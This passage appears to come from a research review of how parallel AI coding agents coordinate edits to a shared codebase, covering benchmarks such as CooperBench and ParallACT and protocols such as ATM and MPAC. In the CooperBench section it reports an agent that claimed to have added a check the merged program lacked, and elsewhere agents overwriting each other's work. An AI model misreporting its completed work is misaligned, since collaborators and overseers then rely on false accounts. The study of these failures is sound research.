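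AgentRoom didn't help everywhere. With Sonnet on the ledger, quality fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four. On the trading platform, GPT-5.4 did worse in pairs than alone. In a small test in Rust, pairs averaged 0.740 and single agents 0.714, but Cho and Lee had left out a run in which the two agents defined the same four data types slightly differently in different files. That run scored 0.580, and including it would have lowered the pairs' average to 0.708. Neither a CRDT nor a claim on a file prevents this kind of duplication.

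### Asking permission before writing

A broker can look for conflicts before anything changes. Huang (2026), in *ATM*, describes a system in which agents can't write directly to the files it governs. An agent submits a proposed edit along with a list of the parts of the program it will change and the parts it relies on. The broker compares this with the edits already in progress and applies fixed rules, without asking a language model. If Ana's agent is already changing the function `contact_list`, the verdict depends on what Ben's agent proposes:

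| Ben's proposed edit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Code in another file, with no declared connection | Both go ahead |
| A different function in the same file, with no declared connection | The system combines the two edits and writes them together |
| Code that relies on `contact_list` | One goes after the other |
| `contact_list` itself | Blocked, but the proposal is kept for review or a later attempt |

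So ATM can allow two edits to one file where STORM would refuse the second. If several parts of a program share a list or generated file, ATM also treats it as a possible point of conflict. A separate program checks that the file hasn't changed since an edit was approved, then makes the edit. If the file has changed, the edit goes back for another decision.

The evidence shows that the rules work as designed, but not that they help agents produce better software. ATM gave the expected verdict in all 42 comparisons based on 20 prepared scenarios. In one real case, it combined edits by two companies' models to the same file, and in another, it blocked an overlap before either agent wrote. In a third, it wrongly approved two edits and caught the problem only when applying them. Decisions took a fraction of a millisecond, and applying an edit usually took less than a third of a second. Huang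 hasn't compared ATM with STORM or CodeCRDT, and hasn't proved that every blocked edit will eventually be allowed to proceed.

If Ben's agent doesn't declare that its code relies on `contact_list`, and ATM's analysis of the code doesn't find the connection, the broker will let both edits through.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
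| Version checks (STORM) | An accepted write rests on current versions of the files the agent is known to have read | Redone edits and needless refusals | Terminal commands, and clashes between files that neither agent has read |
| Notices and repairs (CoAgent) | The result matches some one-at-a-time order, if agents judge the notices correctly | Some extra tokens, and an undo step for every tool | Notices an agent misjudges |
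| Automatic merging (CodeCRDT) | All copies converge and no insertion is lost | Up to 39% more time on some tasks | Duplicate functions and any other clash in meaning |
| Merging with claims (AgentRoom) | The same, and only one agent can hold the claim to a file | Time spent on claims and messages | Edits without a claim, and clashes between files |
| A broker (ATM) | Edits approved to run in parallel have no known overlap | A description of every edit, and waiting | Undeclared connections that its analysis doesn't find |

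No experiment has compared all five on the same tasks, and the tests of STORM, CodeCRDT and AgentRoom gave the agents a common goal. For Ana and Ben, the most useful feature may be the information an agent gets when its edit is refused. Under STORM, Ben's agent would get Ana's new line and a note that the line makes the list ignore capital letters. That is enough for the agent to write a single line that satisfies both requests, even if Ben doesn't know about Ana.

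## Can agents with separate requests coordinate by exchanging messages?

The methods for editing one live copy mostly act when an agent submits an edit, after it has chosen a design. If Ana's agent messaged Ben's agent its plan, the two could agree on a design before either changed a file. Researchers have tried this with agents that know they are teammates and with agents that start out unaware of each other.

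### Teammates that do worse than one agent

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one new feature each to add to the same program. They built 652 such pairs of features from 12 open-source libraries. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers confirmed that they are compatible by writing, for each group of features, a joint solution that passes every test. But the researchers' separate solutions conflict in 77.3% of the pairs, so the agents usually had a reason to coordinate.

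Each agent worked on its own copy and saw only its own feature. The researchers told each agent that they would merge the two branches and that it should agree on exact line numbers with the other agent to prevent conflicts. Each agent had a tool for sending messages, and messages it received appeared automatically in its next prompt. For comparison, a single agent added both features.

| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
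|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

The three strongest models lost roughly 40% to 60% of their successes when two agents shared the work.

Taking the message tool away barely changed how often pairs succeeded. GPT-5 succeeded in 27.9% of pairs either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better without messages (27.3% against 25.9%). The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, and these reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's success rate was 20.4% with messages and 13.9% without. But that advantage disappeared once the graders also tried simple repairs, such as keeping both versions of a conflicting passage.

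Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents were fairly good at agreeing where to edit and poor at agreeing what to build. One of their examples is very close to Ana and Ben's. Jinja, a Python tool for generating web pages, has a function that groups items, for instance users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which should be off by default. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers. The second agent reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, although the first had earlier said, correctly, that it was off. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed.

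Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific line numbers more often. They asked fewer questions, probably because agents ask more questions when things are already going wrong.

### Why the teammates failed

The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause. The most common cause, at 42%, was a wrong expectation about the other agent. In one run, an agent told its partner exactly where it would insert a piece of code, and the partner then went ahead as if that code would not exist.

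Broken commitments accounted for another 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported adding it, but the merged program did not contain it. Its partner had relied on the report and could not see the other branch. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as when an agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the wrong expectations. Models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. An agent on a separate branch can't check anything its partner reports, so it may rely on the code it can see instead. The researchers haven't tested this. They suggest that agents paste code into their messages, such as the first line of a function, to give the other agent something definite to build on.

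On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of the fall was unavoidable if each extra agent added a feature that also had to work. But if each feature had the same independent chance of working, success would have fallen only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

### Did newer models close the gap?

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025. In October 2026, Khatua and colleagues presented a revised version of the study that compares agents with humans. Pairs of human developers solved about nine in ten tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved about three in ten, so splitting the work doesn't have to cause many failures. The best models in the study failed about half the time when working together, even when each agent could build its own feature alone. The revised version also lists difficulty with version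 control tools as a cause of failure.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, found problems with the test set and excluded 183 of its 652 pairs, many because the hidden tests required a name or an output format that the task description never mentioned. On the remaining 469 pairs, two GPT-5.5 agents that could also use Git to coordinate succeeded 59.1% of the time. That is about double GPT-5's original score, but the better model, the use of Git and the removal of faulty pairs all contributed.

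Newer models can still do worse when they split the work. Du and colleagues compared three arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs. A single agent solved 26, two ordinary teammates solved 13, and two agents using the researchers' own system, Relic, solved 28. In Relic, agents can turn a recurring problem into a rule that the software enforces. The two agents also review each other's pull requests, test the combined program, and submit one joint result. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* mentions a similar remedy, which is to check regularly how well the agents' code fits together.

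On all 469 pairs, Relic with Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.1%. This score may be slightly too high, because Du and colleagues looked for faulty problems while Relic was already running, and the pairs they excluded contained 123 of its failures and 21 of its successes. They excluded the same pairs for every system, but they hadn't searched for faults by following the other systems' failures. The 47-pair comparison is also too small to establish that Relic beats a single agent, though the gap between Relic and ordinary teammates is large.

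### How ParallACT tests separate requests

Ana's and Ben's agents have a harder problem than the agents in CooperBench, which know that they have a teammate and that their work will be merged. Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT to study agents that don't know this. It has 155 pairs of requests for 11 open-source projects, of which 85 pairs are contradictory and 70 are complementary. In each pair, request A is a task from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of programming problems, and request B is invented but is something a different developer might plausibly have asked for. The researchers wrote 27 pairs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the other 128 with those as examples, and the researchers reviewed every one.

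A contradictory pair had to meet five conditions:

1. The original program fails the tests for both requests.
2. A model solution for each request passes that request's tests.
3. Applying the two solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging the two solutions with Git fails them too.
5. A joint solution written for the purpose passes.

In a complementary pair, the two solutions combined had to pass a test of how the parts worked together, which neither could pass alone.

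One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function that checks whether a name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Request A would tighten the rules, including by banning letters such as "ž". Request B would add an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. The two model solutions rewrite the same lines. A joint solution can split a name at the dots and apply the stricter rules to each part.

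The researchers chose pairs in which separate work tends to clash, so their results show how well agents deal with clashes but not how common clashes are.

The researchers tested seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. One was Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The other six were Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, each in both Claude Code and Codex. These three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they worked on all 155 pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 85 of the pairs, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary.

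### How much awareness and messages help

A run succeeded only if the final program met both requests. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, with each arrangement's token use as a multiple of the single agent's. An output token counts as five input tokens, roughly in line with Anthropic's prices. In a hand-off, one agent finishes, then the other starts from the files it left.

| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
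|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Parallel agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Parallel agents, aware of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Parallel agents, best message channel | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

The drop from one agent to two unaware agents is unlikely to be chance for either kind of request (p < 0.001 for contradictory and p = 0.02 for complementary). Lack of skill doesn't explain the drop. In a further test on the contradictory pairs, each parallel agent could run the tests for its own request any number of times. Each agent's code passed its own tests in 98% of pairs, but the combined program passed in only 38%. A single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%.

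Telling each agent that another was at work made no significant difference, though it can still help in particular cases. In one pair of complementary tasks, the agents had to get a security scanner called Vuls to recognise a make of network switch. One agent had to identify the hardware, and the other had to list the right software for it. When the second agent didn't know about the first, it wrote its own code to identify the hardware, and the two versions conflicted. The pair succeeded in every parallel arrangement in which the agents knew of each other.

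Mediratta and colleagues tried four message channels, combining two ways of delivering messages with two rules for when to send them. Messages went through either a shared file or separate inboxes for each agent in Redis, a data store. Agents either could write whenever they liked or were told to exchange plans at set points, such as before starting and after each significant change. Success rates ranged from 20% to 32% on contradictory pairs and from 63% to 77% on complementary ones. Inboxes with set exchange points did best on both kinds of pair. On contradictory pairs, this channel did significantly better than no awareness (p = 0.04), but the evidence is weak because it was the best of four channels. On complementary pairs, the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

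The open-weight models provide stronger evidence, because there are six sets of results instead of one. These are their average success rates with the same arrangements:

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 60% | 72% |
| Parallel agents, unaware of each other | 19% | 53% |
| Parallel agents, aware of each other | 19% | 58% |
| Parallel agents, inboxes with set points | 28% | 64% |
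| One hand-off | 60% | 71% |

With all six combinations pooled, agents did clearly better with the message channel than with no awareness, for both kinds of request (p < 0.001). The channel raised scores by about ten points, and runs with it cost roughly 1.5 times as much as a single agent on contradictory pairs and 1.3 times as much on complementary ones. With every model, the agents still scored far below a single agent on contradictory pairs. These averages aren't directly comparable with the results for Claude Opus 4.8 because they include 70 extra, harder pairs.

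In another test, one agent received both requests but had to delegate each to a sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored 58% and 77%, not significantly below a single agent doing the work itself. The open-weight models dropped significantly, to 46% and 59%.

Mediratta and colleagues then read every failed run by Claude Opus 4.8 in the single-agent and parallel arrangements. When a single agent failed, it had nearly always misunderstood what the tests required. By contrast, in 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets. Almost all of those cases had a merge conflict. On complementary pairs, the most common failure was that the two halves merged cleanly but didn't match on a name, a function's inputs or the format of some data.

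### Messages that arrive too late

The agents in ParallACT mostly wrote about the right things. In 88% of the contradictory conversations and 76% of the complementary ones, they discussed the code or interface that their requests had in common. CooperBench, by contrast, reported vague and inaccurate messages, although the two studies used different models, tasks and instructions.

The agents also usually sent their first message before editing anything, in about four fifths of contradictory turns and slightly more of the complementary ones. But recipients read only 21% to 23% of messages before making their own first edit. About a third of all messages were never read, and more than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished.

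The agents had to run a command to see new messages, and they mostly did so at the start and end of their work. Two agents that start together both find an empty inbox. By the time they check again, each has finished a design that the other's message might have changed. Ana's agent could have sent a clear plan for sorting names without affecting what Ben's agent wrote.

In CooperBench, each message went straight into the recipient's prompt, but messages didn't raise the agents' success rate. Automatic delivery may work better with newer models, but ParallACT didn't include it.

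### Agreements that still produce conflicts

Agents reached a definite agreement in 59% of the contradictory conversations and 74% of the complementary ones. They might settle on a function's name, for example, or on who would edit which part. Instructions to exchange plans at set points made agreements more common, raising the rate from 46% to 72% on contradictory pairs and from 57% to 90% on complementary ones. (Claude Sonnet 5 classified the conversations. It agreed with a human reader on 90% of a sample of 30.)

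Agreement helped on complementary pairs, where 75% of runs with an agreement succeeded, compared with 57% of runs without one. The difference was smaller on contradictory pairs, at 36% against 24%. On those pairs, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those conflicted runs succeeded.

Two agents can agree on a design and both write it. Git then reports a conflict if their versions differ at all, even in a variable name, quotation mark style or import order. If Ana's and Ben's agents had agreed on a single line that met both requests but written its two options in different orders, their branches would have conflicted even though both lines were correct. In other runs, each agent left the merging to its partner, or both avoided the contested code, so neither wrote the joint version.

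The agents therefore also need to agree on who will write the shared part. The best evidence comes from a setup where the researchers told each agent the other's full request. Claude Opus 4.8 then succeeded on 56% of contradictory pairs and 83% of complementary ones. In 85% of the 48 contradictory conversations the researchers could analyse, the agents assigned the contested code to one of them. Conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest.

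That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. If 85% of 48 runs had an owner, only about seven did not, and a 29% success rate among those seven means two successes. The pairs for which agents easily chose an owner may also have been easier to begin with. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, so a single agent did the work after a discussion.

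It is also unclear how much of the gain from 32% to 56% came from knowing the other request, because the researchers gave these agents other help too. They told the agents that a merge would follow and that both requests had to hold afterwards, and they added a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a reply. In the ordinary message arrangements, they told agents only that another agent was working on a related request. The extra instructions may explain some of the gain, and they would be much easier to provide in a real project than every other user's request.

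On contradictory pairs, the arrangement cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent. With the open-weight models, it reached 48% on these pairs, compared with 28% for ordinary messages and 60% for a single agent.

### Can software repair the merge afterwards?

The parallel results already include some repair. Mediratta and colleagues combined each pair of finished patches in three ways: applying one after the other, merging them with Git, and using a small language model to resolve any remaining conflicts. They counted a success if any of the three combinations passed.

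| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both patches applied in turn | Git merge | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, unaware agents | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Contradictory, best message channel | 22% | 22% | 32% |
| Complementary, unaware agents | 51% | 54% | 54% |
| Complementary, best message channel | 63% | 69% | 77% |

The small model seems to have helped more when the agents had exchanged messages, perhaps because their patches then differed mainly in wording. None of its gains over Git was significant for Claude Opus 4.8. The gains were clearer with the open-weight models, where the small model raised unaware agents' success on contradictory pairs from 9% to 19%. But no parallel arrangement with ordinary messages came close to a single agent's success rate on those pairs.

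This doesn't show that repairing conflicts afterwards is a poor strategy in general. The model came from CooperBench, where Khatua and colleagues deliberately kept it tiny so that it would resolve only trivial conflicts. Its input is the conflicting passage and about five lines on either side, without either request. A strong model that could read both requests, edit the whole program and run the tests might do far better. ParallACT doesn't test this approach, although a hand-off comes fairly close to it.

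### Why taking turns works better

With a hand-off, there is nothing to merge. If Ana's agent goes first, Ben's agent finds her change already in the code and builds on it. Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory pairs rose from 16% with unaware parallel agents to 54% with a hand-off (p < 0.001), using practically the same number of tokens. The improvement on complementary pairs, from 57% to 77%, could be chance. With the open-weight models, both improvements were significant in all six combinations. Hand-offs did about as well as a single agent, and the remaining differences could be chance for both groups of models.

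For example, Claude Opus 4.8 failed the Ansible pair in every parallel arrangement, even when each agent knew the other's request. It succeeded in every arrangement where the agents took turns, because the second agent could add the option for dots to the existing, stricter function.

The order in which the agents worked sometimes mattered. When the agent with request B went first, the open-weight models' success on contradictory pairs fell from 60% to 46%. Giving each agent a second turn did not significantly change Claude Opus 4.8's success compared with a single hand-off. With four turns in total, it scored 50% on contradictory pairs and 80% on complementary ones, while the cost rose to 1.88 and 1.49 times the single agent's.

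The main risk in taking turns is that the second agent removes the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues counted an overwrite whenever an agent deleted at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs and 5% on complementary pairs. The first agent's request succeeded in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. Both requests succeeded in 26% and 55% of these runs, respectively.

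### Why edit history led to more overwriting

The researchers expected agents to respect each other's work more if they could see who had changed what, so in half of the arrangements where agents took turns, they told the later agent that it could look up its predecessor's changes in Git's log. Instead, overwrites rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. When agents had two turns each, the share of runs in which one agent restored work that the other had removed also rose, from 15% to 39%. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance.

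The agents' transcripts suggest an explanation. Without the history, an agent sometimes treated the earlier change as part of how the program already worked, and extended it. With the history, the agent could see that someone had recently edited the code it needed. It often judged that edit against its own request and replaced it as a failed attempt to fulfill that request. The history also made it easy for an agent to restore its own earlier version. Agents used Git commands in 31% of these restorations with the history and 7% without it.

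The wording of the instructions probably made the mistake more likely. The researchers told the later agent that another agent had already worked in the repository, but not that the other agent had a different request. An agent that knows only its own task has some reason to assume that a predecessor was attempting the same one. A line such as "this makes the list ignore capital letters, as Ana asked" might have prevented that. ParallACT didn't try such notes. Short notes about purpose seemed to help the agents in STORM, the system that checks whether an agent's reading is out of date, but those agents shared a goal.

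The extra overwriting lowered joint success only modestly. With history, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on contradictory pairs fell from 54% to 50%, which could be chance, and the open-weight models' rate fell from 60% to 53%. Success on complementary pairs hardly changed.

### Do hand-offs work with more agents?

Mediratta and colleagues regard taking turns as unrealistic for large projects, because with 100 agents the last would have to wait for 99 others. This is a strong objection to putting every request in one queue, but only requests that affect each other need to take turns. In the simulation of real pull requests described earlier, a scheduler that predicted overlapping edits removed most of them and took much less time than running everything in sequence. But such a scheduler would miss complementary requests that involve different files.

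ParallACT has only two agents in each run, so it doesn't show whether a fifth or tenth agent would preserve the work of all the agents before it. If each hand-off on a contradictory request carried the same independent 23% risk of an overwrite, a chain of five agents, with four hand-offs, would have a 65% chance of at least one overwrite. Larger groups of requests that all contradict one another must be rarer than contradictory pairs, but a popular file in a busy project could receive several such requests in a week.

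## How can a new agent join a project that another system already runs?

In ParallACT's hand-offs, the researchers decided which agent went first and when the other took over, but nobody does that in an ordinary project. Suppose Ana's agent has spent the morning on the contact program. It has an unfinished branch, a copy of the program running on port 3000 and a claim on one failing test. At noon, Ben starts an agent on the same project. His agent is a newcomer, an agent that starts work on a project where another system is already active.

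### The steps of joining

| Step | What Ben's agent does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Looks for recent commits, open pull requests, running processes and claims | It treats a busy project as an idle one and repeats or overwrites work |
| Identify itself | Gives its own name and Ben's | Ana's agent can't tell whom to ask about a change |
| Read the rules and current state | Reads the project's instructions, claims and latest code | It breaks an agreement it has never heard of |
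| Declare its plan | Lists what it intends to change and why | The overlap comes to light only at the merge |
| Receive a scope and permissions | Gets write access to its own branch and test database | A mistake can damage anything its tools can reach |
| Submit work | Fetches the latest version, tests the combination and opens a pull request | Its change fits a version that no longer exists |
| Withdraw | Releases its claims, stops its processes and hands over unfinished work | Old claims block other agents, and a forgotten process keeps the port |

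A new agent has to read the current code before it can identify the files it will need, and nobody can sensibly limit its access until it has identified them.

### Noticing that someone else is at work

A new agent should expect other agents to be working on the project at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* cites a count of 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. These overlapping pull requests came from only 40.2% of the repositories, so an agent that joins a quiet project may well be the only one working on it.

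A commit or pull request names its author, but the work it shows is already done or nearly done. A running process shows that something is happening now, but often not for whom. A claim can show both who is responsible and that the work is under way, if the agent that made it is still running. None of these shows a branch that exists only on Ana's laptop.

Agents don't always respond well to someone else's changes, even when the signs of those changes are clear. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine coding models in a workspace that a simulated user also edited. When an agent reached the relevant code, the test changed that code and sent the agent a message from the user. Some agents kept code that conflicted with the change. Others replaced it without properly rereading the project or testing the result. A new agent that gets no message has even less information about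 what changed.

Software can detect some of the agents' changes automatically. In Nerveplane, a system from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents register with a background program that regularly checks each one's worktree for changed files. It then alerts any agents the change may affect, including those in other repositories that use a changed interface, so agents don't have to announce their edits. But the program doesn't detect changes by an agent that never registers. Each machine also has its own background program, so Ana's and Ben's laptops would need some further connection.

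Knowing why someone changed a file is also more useful than knowing only that they did. In the hand-offs described earlier, access to the edit history led agents to overwrite more of each other's work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that didn't know about each other assumed that unexplained changes were deliberate interference.

### Rules that outlast the agents who made them

Du and colleagues give the example of two agents, A and B, that agree to fetch the latest main branch, rerun the tests and get a review before merging. If agent C later replaces B, C will not have made that agreement, so the rule has to be part of the project, where C will find it.

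In Anthropic's compiler experiment, each session started in a fresh container, so every agent was in effect a newcomer and learned what the others were doing from the repository's code, tests and claim files. But all those agents had the same instructions, which included how to make a claim. Ben's agent may not know that the project has a folder for claims or what the files in it mean.

### How MPAC handles a newcomer

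*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, April 2026) turns most of these steps into a protocol, a fixed set of messages that any agent can learn to send and understand. It covers cases in which agents serve different principals and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Two better-known protocols, MCP and A2A, do not cover such cases. MCP connects an agent to its tools, and A2A lets one agent delegate tasks to others.

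All messages in MPAC pass through a central server called the coordinator, which keeps order among separate agents but doesn't carry out their requests itself. MPAC has 21 types of message.

| Group | Messages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session | `HELLO`, `SESSION_INFO`, `HEARTBEAT`, `GOODBYE`, `SESSION_CLOSE`, `COORDINATOR_STATUS` | Joining, showing that an agent is still running, and leaving |
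| Intent | `INTENT_ANNOUNCE`, `INTENT_UPDATE`, `INTENT_WITHDRAW`, `INTENT_CLAIM`, `INTENT_CLAIM_STATUS` | Announcing, changing or dropping a plan, or taking over the plan of an agent that has disappeared |
| Operation | `OP_PROPOSE`, `OP_COMMIT`, `OP_REJECT`, `OP_SUPERSEDE`, `OP_BATCH_COMMIT` | Proposing, recording, refusing or replacing changes |
| Conflict | `CONFLICT_REPORT`, `CONFLICT_ACK`, `CONFLICT_ESCALATE`, `RESOLUTION` | Recording a conflict, taking a position on it and settling it |
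| Error | `PROTOCOL_ERROR` | Reporting an invalid message or a similar fault |

A newcomer goes through them roughly like this:

1. **Join.** The agent sends `HELLO` with its identity, the roles it wants and, in stricter sessions, a credential such as a password-like token. The server replies with the session's rules and the roles it grants. It rejects every other message from an agent that hasn't completed this step.
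2. **Announce.** The agent states its objective, its scope (the files or other resources it will touch), a priority and an expiry time.
3. **Learn of a conflict.** If two scopes overlap, the server issues a conflict report with its own identifier, a category, a severity and the agents involved.
4. **Take a position.** Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can give reasons.
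5. **Settle it.** An agent with the role of owner or arbiter can issue a binding resolution. Participants can also pass the dispute to a designated arbiter. If nobody settles it in time, the server freezes the overlapping scope and refuses new changes there.
6. **Commit.** Each change carries a fingerprint of the affected files before and after the edit. If the first fingerprint doesn't match the current files, the server rejects the change, as in the version checks described earlier.
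7. **Leave.** In its `GOODBYE`, the agent states whether its remaining plans should end, pass to someone else or expire. If an agent crashes instead, the server notices the missing heartbeats and suspends its plans, and another agent can apply to take them over.

A session can also require approval before each change. The agent then proposes a change, waits for the server's permission, makes the change and reports it.

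### Two agents that want the same file

Qian and colleagues tried MPAC on a small web application with five Python files and several deliberate faults. They told one Claude agent to act as a security engineer and another as a code-quality engineer, and let each choose its own work. The security agent decided to fix a faulty check for expired logins, which involved `auth.py` and `auth_middleware.py`. The code-quality agent planned to remove duplicated login code from the same two files and `models.py`.

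Both agents announced their plans, and the server reported a medium-severity overlap before either had changed anything. Each agent was then asked what to do in a separate call to Claude. The security agent wanted to go first because the fault it was fixing was critical, and suggested that the other agent adapt its work afterwards. The code-quality agent independently said that its own task could wait. After the security agent committed its fix, the code-quality agent submitted an edit based on the old files, and the server rejected it. The code-quality agent then fetched the new versions, redid its work and succeeded.

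So the agreement alone was not enough. The code-quality agent had accepted second place but still sent in an edit that didn't account for the first agent's fix. Without the version check, that edit could have undone the fix the code-quality agent had just called urgent.

The demonstration shows that the messages work with real language models and can reveal an overlap before any editing begins. It provides little evidence of how well agents settle disputes, because this one was easy to settle: one design could satisfy both agents, one task was plainly more urgent, and both agents ran on Claude, which probably judges urgency the same way in either role. There was no matching run without MPAC, and Qian and colleagues don't report testing the finished application.

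The server also relies on the lists of files that agents declare. Like ATM, the broker described earlier, it can therefore miss a clash between edits to different files.

A second test measured speed. Three Claude agents reviewed a pull request that affected three connected parts of a program. Working one after another, with a person relaying questions between them, they took 131.76 seconds. With MPAC, they worked in parallel and took 27.38 seconds, 4.8 times as fast. The time lost to waiting and rework fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the models' thinking time hardly changed.

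Running the agents in parallel without a protocol would probably have produced much of that gain. Less waiting and rework cut the agents' combined time from about 132 to 60 seconds, a factor of 2.2. The other factor of 2.2 came from doing the remaining work in parallel. Three parallel agents without MPAC would have been a fairer baseline. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each arrangement only once. They also didn't compare the quality of the reviews, only the times.

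PyPI's *mpac-protocol*, the download page for the Python version, describes the software as experimental and not yet stable enough for production use. By default, the software requires no credential and uses the protocol's basic level, at which agents should announce their plans but don't have to.

### Field ownership in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, has a simpler and much better established method. It stores each program's desired settings as an object with named fields. Its server-side apply feature also records who manages each field. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains the rules.

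Suppose the contact program now runs on a Kubernetes server. Ana's agent has set the field `replicas`, the number of copies to run, to 3. Ben's agent expects more visitors and applies settings in which `replicas` is 5. Kubernetes refuses the request, and as Kubernetes (2022) explains, the error message lists the disputed fields and their owners in a form that software can read. Ben's agent has three options:

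| What Ben's agent does | Value afterwards | Owner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request with an option that forces the change | 5 | Ben's agent |
| Leaves `replicas` out of its request | 3 | Ana's agent |
| Changes its own setting to 3 and applies it | 3 | Both agents |

If the two agents share the field, neither can apply a different value without getting the same error. If Ben's agent changes only a memory limit that nobody else manages, it gets no error, even though that setting belongs to the same object.

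The documentation also explains how an owner can give up a field. Suppose Ana wants an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies to the number of visitors, to take over `replicas`. If she deletes the field from her settings before the autoscaler has written to it, the field has no owner, so Kubernetes resets it to the default and the program drops from three copies to one. She can avoid this by keeping the field in her settings until the autoscaler has changed it and Kubernetes reports a conflict, or by creating a temporary owner that holds the value at 3 until the autoscaler takes over.

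Field ownership depends on each agent using its own name. The usual command-line tool, `kubectl`, uses the name "kubectl" unless the user chooses another. If both agents kept that default, Kubernetes would treat them as one owner, and Ben's agent could change Ana's value without an error. Kubernetes would also delete any field that Ana's agent had applied and Ben's left out, because it would treat the omission as the owner's request to remove the field.

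The check is also easy to bypass. An ordinary update, unlike an apply request, never fails because of ownership and takes the field over. Forcing a change doesn't require the previous owner's consent. Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers, the programs that keep objects in a desired state, always force conflicts over the objects they manage, since they may be unable to resolve these conflicts. Strimzi (2026), for example, first tries without force, then forces the change and logs this so that users can find out. Two controllers that force different values for the same field could overwrite each other indefinitely.

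The method would be hard to apply to program code because a line like `names.sort()` has no permanent name, unlike the field `replicas`, which everyone can identify and which holds one number. Also, the best answer to Ana's and Ben's requests is a new line that neither of them proposed, and none of the three options in the table would produce it.

### Cooperating without any agreement

Both systems assume that the participants use them. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, point out that nobody can enforce a protocol on agents that belong to different parties, so agents will also need to work out how to collaborate as they go.

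Researchers have studied this problem, called ad hoc teamwork, since well before language models. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build a single agent that could join a group of strangers and be useful. The paper introduces the problem with a bicycle accident in a foreign park, where several strangers rush to help. They need to call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they may not share a language. In another example, a good pick-up soccer player who finds that the team has no goalkeeper takes that position.

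They also proposed a way to compare two candidate newcomers. An evaluator removes a random member from a team that can do the task, puts the first candidate in the gap, and records the team's score, then does the same with the second candidate. After many rounds with different teams and tasks, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The test measures what a newcomer adds to a team, which may differ from how well it works alone.

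*Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) lists three things a newcomer must work out: what the team is doing, how each member behaves, and what it should therefore do itself. Early research usually assumed that the newcomer already knew the first two. Later work added groups with several newcomers, varying numbers of strangers, and agents that arrive at different times. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared many of the field's algorithms in three games and found that none was consistently best. Modeling teammates helped mainly when they had distinct roles.

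Davidson and colleagues tested how well 32 language models collaborate. They gave two agents copies of one maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and required them to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse when working with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both halves. One pair failed because the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second read them as column and row. Neither noticed because the start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way. Letting a stronger model write the opening messages recovered much of the lost performance, apparently because it first explained its notation. These models date from 2025, but a newcomer can imitate the better ones with little effort by defining its terms in its first message.

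### Why the shared goal matters

Stone and colleagues describe the goals in their setting as "perfectly aligned", since everyone in the park wants to help the victim. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) also allows teammates to have goals of their own, such as earning a bonus for scoring in football, as long as these do not conflict with the common task.

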